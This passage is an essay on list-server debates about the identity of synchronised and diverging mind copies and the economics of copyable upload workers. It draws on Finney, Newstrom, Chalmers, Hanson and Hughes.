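That is close to how Finney described it on 15 July. Newstrom had asked whether a person's body and brain would still be alive if somebody shot them while a synchronised upload kept running. Finney said they would be dead but the person would be alive, much as a person outlives a severed finger. He called the comparison somewhat misleading, and it is, because a finger has no wish to go on living. Newstrom thought each running mind had that wish. In a passage that Peter McCluskey, another list member, quoted later that month, Newstrom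 said he had no complaint about the copy. He said duplication would make two Harvey Newstroms, both capable of great things, and killing either would be murder.

So if one half is removed while the divider insulates, Newstrom would count it as a death and Finney as the loss of a spare copy. Watching the computer can't settle the disagreement, because the remaining half would behave the same way whichever of them is right.

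Others on the list joined in. Newstrom objected with a "Mysticism Alert!" to the idea that consciousness exists outside the body and outside space. Clark (1998), in *This is just a copy*, answered that a brain without senses can't detect its own position, so position can't make two identical brains feel different. Clark's argument shows that the two would feel alike, which Newstrom could accept, but not that there is only one of them. Newstrom also saw no scientific basis for his consciousness jumping to the copy when the original died. McCluskey replied that the copy would have the same kind of causal link to the original as a person waking up has to whoever went to bed. This reply is better than Clark's because it doesn't require anything to jump. It didn't persuade Newstrom, who in May 2000 still wanted to find a way for "this consciousness stream" to continue.

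### Copies that have drifted apart

All the July cases involve perfectly synchronized copies. They don't cover two people who share a past but have spent the afternoon in different rooms. Finney said repeatedly that copies stop being the same once their experiences differ.

In 1997 he had passed on a puzzle about this from Lee Corbin, another list member. One button erases your last five minutes of memory. Another painlessly kills you and wakes a copy made five minutes ago. Either way, the same five minutes of memory are lost, and the only difference is which brain carries on. Somebody who would press the first button but not the second must think that keeping the same brain matters.

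On 31 August 1998 Finney said that if temporary copies were easy to make, he suspected he "could get comfortable" with ending his own life as one of them, provided a very recent copy continued. He thought he would get used to it with practice. He noted that he already lost his last drowsy thoughts every night, because people don't remember them in the morning. All the copies could also press the button together, with one chosen at random to survive, so that the survivor would have practised too. And if every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, he added, he would go on somewhere anyway.

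This is much more cautious than his claim about synchronised copies. He was predicting how he would feel about a real loss, and did not say nothing would be lost. The practice is also poor evidence of safety, since only survivors remember pressing the button.

In November Finney returned to identical copies on the everything-list. Jacques Mallah had argued that if there are 100 copies of you and 50 are killed, you are 50% likely to be killed. Finney answered that if the copies are identical you are still alive, because there was only ever "one consciousness, instantiated in parallel across 100 brains". He imagined 100 computers running one conscious program in lockstep, and thought the program would feel nothing if somebody shut down 50. He then imagined joining the matching points of all the circuits with wires, which would make the 100 machines a single computer with spare parts, and gave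 the same answer. Anybody who answers differently in the two cases has to explain what happens as the resistance of the wires varies smoothly from one case to the other, and Finney thought it unreasonable that a mind should split at some exact resistance.

The question about feeling doesn't settle the matter, because a program running on a single computer wouldn't feel anything either if somebody cut the power instantly, and it would still be gone. The varying resistance is the stronger argument, and it is a good objection to a sharp boundary. But Bostrom's idea of fractional experiences avoids one without reducing the 100 minds to one mind.

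### Chalmers on uploading

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. Finney's cases do not separate them. His computer cases start with a mind that is already a program, so they assume it is conscious. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious could agree that none of the changes kills anyone, because they would believe the computer never contained a conscious person.

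David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues that uploads could be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. The patient behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, the patient would be missing much of their experience while insisting they were fine. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he thinks consciousness most likely stays throughout. Bostrom found a gap in an earlier version of this argument. The *amount* of experience might shrink while its quality stayed the same, and then the patient would have nothing to notice.

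Chalmers gives two arguments about survival that point in opposite directions. Suppose a machine uploads Dave without harming his brain, leaving a BioDave and a DigiDave. It seems natural to say that only BioDave is Dave, and if so, destroying the brain should not turn DigiDave into Dave. This is close to Newstrom's complaint. For the second argument, suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he should survive the whole process. If he survives it over years, he should also survive it over hours or seconds, and it's hard to see why doing it all at once should be different. Finney used the same method, moving by small steps from a case everybody accepts to one that many people don't.

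Chalmers allows that someone might say survival comes in degrees, because small steps can add up to a large change. He thinks a sceptic does better to say that the person survives through the intermediate stages, which an instant upload skips. This also answers Finney's 1996 question. Moving a program line by line might matter because each partly moved version connects the old program to the new one.

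Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on people who split. Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either, and survival might be what matters. This view fits copies that have diverged, and it gives Newstrom's two Harveys equal standing.

Chalmers disagrees with Finney about synchronised copies. He imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same conscious states as him. If somebody kills the twin, Chalmers survives, and if somebody kills Chalmers, he dies. On Finney's view, neither killing ends the person as long as the twins stay synchronised. Chalmers calls the view that having the same sort of conscious states is enough for survival extreme, but he says little against it. The divider makes it harder to be sure how many minds there are, but somebody can accept that some cases are hard to count and still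 be sure that her twin is not her.

Chalmers was inclined to think that destructive uploading preserves the person, but he would hesitate to try it and much preferred gradual uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which he cites, 38% leaned towards the view that a person would survive teleportation with new matter, and 31% towards the view that the person would die. If Finney had followed his rule of deferring to the average opinion, he would have been very unsure of his own view.

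His cases show that people are inconsistent if they accept one kind of transfer and refuse another without a reason. Newstrom was harder to fault this way, because he was willing to call even a pause a temporary death.

### Whether Finney changed his mind

In January 1999 someone wrote on the everything-list that the speed, number and medium of a program's instantiations "are irrelevant". The archive doesn't name the sender, but the view matches the one Finney had expressed two months earlier. Finney (2002) described the work of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who concluded that there is only one conscious entity and that everybody is part of it. Zuboff was also the only writer Bostrom could find who had argued that two identical brains share a single experience.

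By 2005 Finney had come to think that the number of copies mattered. In April he wrote that copying a mind doubles its *measure*, the weight it has in working out what an observer should expect to experience. In June he discussed a traveller who is teleported to Washington and Moscow at once, with ten copies later running in Moscow, and treated those ten as having ten times the measure. By that reasoning, destroying 50 of 100 identical copies halves your measure even if you are still alive. Mallah had said the same about measure in 1998, though he then treated the loss as a 50% chance of death.

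Finney had also come to doubt the question itself. In a message that Stathis Papaioannou quoted that June, Finney wrote that there is no "fact of the matter" about what it is like to be copied, only the experiences and memories of each person at each moment and the number of such people. If he was right, he and Newstrom could have agreed on every fact about the divided computer and still felt differently about switching off one half.

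The signed evidence for this change comes from the everything-list, not the blogs, although Overcoming Bias discussed the same puzzles in 2008. A post summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Where Physics Meets Experience* imagined creatures whose brains split down their thickness, like a sheet of paper dividing into two thinner sheets, and asked when one creature becomes two people. Yudkowsky argued in *Timeless Identity* that physics gives particles of the same kind no separate identities, so having the "original" atoms can't make someone the original. He concluded that after a perfect duplication "There is no copy; there are two originals." This is a good answer to people who think identity depends on having the same atoms, but Newstrom hadn't mentioned atoms. He objected to killing one of the two because he already believed both would be the real Harvey Newstrom.

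## What copyable minds would do to an economy

A copy of a worker can do the original's job whether or not she is the same person, so copying can change what the job pays. Hanson explained why in his 1994 article with the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions or clients, but she would already know contract law, so the lawyer might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of her own computer and repay the loan from her fees. The same offer makes sense for each further copy as long as the job pays more than the lowest income the copies will accept.

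Other lawyers could not protect their pay by refusing to make copies. A few willing uploads could supply the whole market, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep pay up. Many existing lawyers would lose their work even though there would be more lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman. In July 2000 Robert Bradbury, a member of the Extropians list, asked whether pay would fall to roughly the cost of a copy's hardware and energy. Hanson said it would, once enough competitors had entered the market.

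Output can rise while pay falls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose *n* lawyers share a fixed stock of offices, land and equipment, and produce work worth $2 million × √*n* a year, so that each extra lawyer adds less than the last. In a competitive market, a lawyer earns what one more lawyer would add, which is about $1 million ÷ √*n*. Running a copy costs $10,000 a year.

| Lawyers | Total output | Pay per lawyer | Left for owners of capital |
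|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 400 | $40 million | $50,000 | $20 million |
| 2,500 | $100 million | $20,000 | $50 million |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $10,000 | $100 million |

When there are 100 lawyers, a new copy earns about $100,000 and costs $10,000, leaving about $90,000 a year for her and her backers to share. Copying stays profitable until there are 10,000 lawyers, by which point output has risen tenfold and pay has fallen by 90%.

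Pay falls because the lawyers multiply faster than the things they work with. If offices and equipment grew as fast, pay would hold steady. Hanson expected the lawyers to outpace them because an upload needs a computer but no childhood or law school. He expected some delays, since most jobs take some learning on the spot, and he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, raised a related doubt about a newer Hanson essay on fast growth. He compared it with an earlier essay, in which Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as useful as the computer. Trained copies might be quicker to absorb than computers were, but the factories and customers around them would still run at human speed.

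The mechanism also works only if copied people are the cheapest minds to hire. If engineered minds did the work for less, as Tim predicted in 2008, nobody would have a commercial reason to copy the lawyer.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the 100 original lawyers are human, can't live on $10,000 a year and stop working. If each owns 1% of the capital, each lawyer's annual income rises from $200,000, half from pay and half from investments, to $1 million from investments alone. The income of a human lawyer who owns no capital falls from $100,000 to zero.

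Hanson therefore advised his readers to buy shares and property, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and compensate those who lost out, instead of banning copying. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

Econlib (2016), in a critique of *The Age of Em*, found the forecast very comforting for biological humans, arguing that robots would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. That is true of people who own shares, but Hanson assumed in his own article that most wealth before the change would be people's ability to work, which would lose its value.

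On 14 July 2000 Finney predicted that "people will vote restrictions on uploads". He wrote that fear for jobs was behind much of the opposition to immigration, and that uploads would seem far more threatening. Hanson told him that this depended on how widely people had spread their investments, and on how hard other countries would try to stop one country from allowing uploads and making most of its citizens rich. Hanson had argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make matters less fair, because computers would keep getting cheaper and copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every job.

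### Finney's objection

It is harder to say whether the copies themselves would gain. Hanson had written that if uploads choose to make many poor copies, they must prefer that to one rich copy, just as parents prefer children to a life of leisure. On 15 July 2000 Finney recommended the article to the list but doubted this inference. Each upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, yet still agree to make one or two more copies, perhaps because somebody paid it to. Each decision would be rational, but together they would produce a result the uploads disliked. In Finney's example the copies' total income is a billion dollars either way, so adding copies only reduces each one's share.

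Hanson replied to Finney within the hour that this was only a "pecuniary" externality, a loss that reaches people through prices and that somebody else gains. In the invented law market, the 101st lawyer lowers the pay of the other hundred by about $500 each, or $50,000 in all, and the owners of capital gain the same $50,000. The loss and gain cancel out, so Hanson was right about the total. But Finney had asked whether the uploads would like the outcome, and the $50,000 comes out of their pay. Hanson's article did mention that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, but that would help only until a rival family offered to do the work for less.

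Finney also asked whether easy copying would still make everyone rich if governments counted uploads equally with everybody else when redistributing wealth. He suspected that the riches had come from the copies in the first place. The law example supports his suspicion. In it, $100 million is left each year after the copies' running costs. Divided equally among 100 humans and 10,000 copies, that comes to about $9,900 each, far less than the humans had before.

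Hanson replied that some redistribution would leave every creature better off than if there were no uploads. That is true in this example. Giving each human $250,000 uses $25 million and leaves each copy $7,500 a year on top of her running costs. But a copy with a guaranteed $7,500 could afford to work for $2,500, so copying would become profitable again. Unless somebody limited copying, the number of copies would rise and the payment would have to shrink.

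### Hughes and Hanson on mass poverty

James Hughes, a bioethicist, was willing to limit it. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in which a few successful uploads would rule over a vast population earning only enough for electricity and disk space. Hanson and Hughes argued about this by e-mail in March and April 2006.

Hanson said he had not predicted a ruling elite, and that his article was mainly a forecast, not a recommendation. Economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest. He still expected low pay, however. He suggested that uploads might earn a dollar a year without regulation, and he found it hard to imagine regulation raising this more than tenfold, because each increase would make evading the rules more profitable. Keeping pay well above the cost of a new upload would require population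 controls "far more Draconian than those in China today" to prevent most uploads from existing.

A copy earning a dollar a year would not starve, because pay could fall that far only if running a copy cost no more than that. But it would have almost nothing to spare, so Hughes was right that the scenario involves mass poverty by today's standards.

Hughes thought population control made perfect sense, because only people who already exist have rights. He also wanted a basic income, and suggested a law reserving at least 30% of each upload's processing time for her own enrichment. He agreed with Hanson that these rules would reduce the number of uploads, and compared the rules to compulsory schooling, which removed much of the economic incentive to have children.

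Hanson repeatedly asked which poor people Hughes wanted to help. Copies would be poorest per head, but a clan of a million copies might be rich as a whole. Humans would have much higher incomes but would need much more to stay alive. Hughes first answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely". He later granted that it was a serious problem whether to treat a clan as one very rich individual or many poor ones, and wondered about a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

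By the end, Hanson and Hughes disagreed less about economics than about the ethics of creating new people. Hanson thought it was good to create a life worth living, even a poor one. The repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small population of very happy people, did not trouble him. Hughes thought nobody has a duty to create extra people. Someone who agrees with Hughes can accept the whole wage argument and still want to restrict copying.

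### Why anybody would want copies

Finney had put a more personal version of this question to Hanson on 19 July 2000, asking why he would want countless copies of himself who might end up in "bonded servitude or even slavery", living on subsistence wages. They might also be bored, because a mind running very fast would wait subjective centuries for the smallest change in society. Hanson replied that he would enjoy knowing there were "lots of mes around". He cared about whether the copies' lives were worth living, and would not want to create a copy that would rather end its own life.

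This test is less reassuring than it sounds, because investors would choose people likely to pass it. A week earlier, replying to Finney and Bradbury, Hanson had described the ideal candidate for mass copying as "meek", someone who would accept a modest life, not think of complaining if treated reasonably, and not mind when the owner turned him off. If a company picked the one person in a million who would sincerely call such a life worth living, billions of copies might sincerely say the same.

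In December 1998 Finney had imagined a happier use for copies, an "extended family" of duplicates who had grown apart to various degrees but who played together, held reunions and supported each other. Billy Brown doubted that many people would bother. He thought that anyone able to copy minds could also re-engineer them, and could become a single collective mind spread across a few hundred bodies, which would be very hard to kill. Finney (1998) replied that copying a brain differs from re-engineering one as copying a Rembrandt differs from being Rembrandt. He thought uploads might help researchers learn how minds work, but he expected that to take a long time.

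Hanson's forecast depends on the same gap between copying minds and redesigning them, since he thought the upload era would end once people could merge minds or alter them substantially. But he expected competition to remove "frills" that don't add to long-term productivity, so Finney's family of copies would keep holding reunions only if doing so helped them earn more.

### Copying as reproduction

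Finney himself reached one of Hanson's conclusions, that people who want copies would come to outnumber those who don't. In May 2000 Harvey Newstrom said there was no right or wrong answer about which copies to count as oneself. Finney agreed, but said one could still predict which attitudes would spread. He expected the majority to become minds that thought it "right" to duplicate themselves, and right for one to die so that enough copies could live.

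Finney gave a fuller version in a message to the everything-list, sent by 11 June 2005, when Stathis Papaioannou answered it point by point. He wrote that copying is much like biological reproduction. Those who succeed at it take up more of the universe's resources, so their habits spread. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one upload in a thousand makes a copy of herself every year, her copies do the same, and the other 999 make none. After ten years, she and her copies number 1,024.

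In this message, *measure* roughly means the share of the universe's resources that a person occupies. A month later, Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, defined it more strictly as the fraction of all possible programs for a general-purpose computer that would produce a given pattern as output. In the earlier message he reasoned that a first copy adds 100% to a person's measure and death removes 100%, so people used to copying would work as hard to make a copy as people now work to stay alive. They would even make a copy knowing that one of the two would be tortured, rather than accept a small chance of torture without copying. "Copying is such a bonus that it swamps consideration of quality of life", he wrote.

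Papaioannou objected that richer people tend to have fewer children and that hardly anybody wants thousands of them. This objection is weaker for copies than for children, because a copy shares her original's wish to copy and can act on it at once. Hanson had made much the same point in the article Finney read in draft, but he added that uploads who copied themselves too freely would run out of money and eventually fall behind. Finney's version doesn't address who would pay for the copies.

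Papaioannou also objected that what evolution favours is not what people ought to do. Finney had said his approach could predict how people "would and should behave", but his argument supports only the "would". Evolution could spread the misery that Finney had worried about in 2000.

The argument is also in tension with his 1998 claim that a person survives losing 50 of 100 identical copies. If people should value measure as they value their lives, losing half of it is serious even if the person survives.

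Finney was undecided between these positions in June 2002. He first argued that the number of times a program runs is not well defined, so it is meaningless to call an extra identical run good. Two days later he was "on the fence", writing that going from one run to none is the difference between life and death, but the difference between one and two is "life, and maybe more life".

Wei Dai, who ran the everything-list, thought evolution would work against people who valued identical re-runs, because re-runs use up resources without helping anyone survive or reproduce. Finney replied that such people might gather more resources to run themselves again, though he admitted that other uses of the computers would arguably be better for survival. Dai's argument is stronger in an economy like Hanson's. Fifty computers running the same lawyer in lockstep cost fifty times as much as one computer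 and draft the same contract. Competition would favour copies who do different work, so the comparison with reproduction gives no reason to value the identical copies discussed in 1998.

Only the idea of measure does that. But it requires a definite number of copies, and Finney had designed his divided computer to show that there may be no such number.
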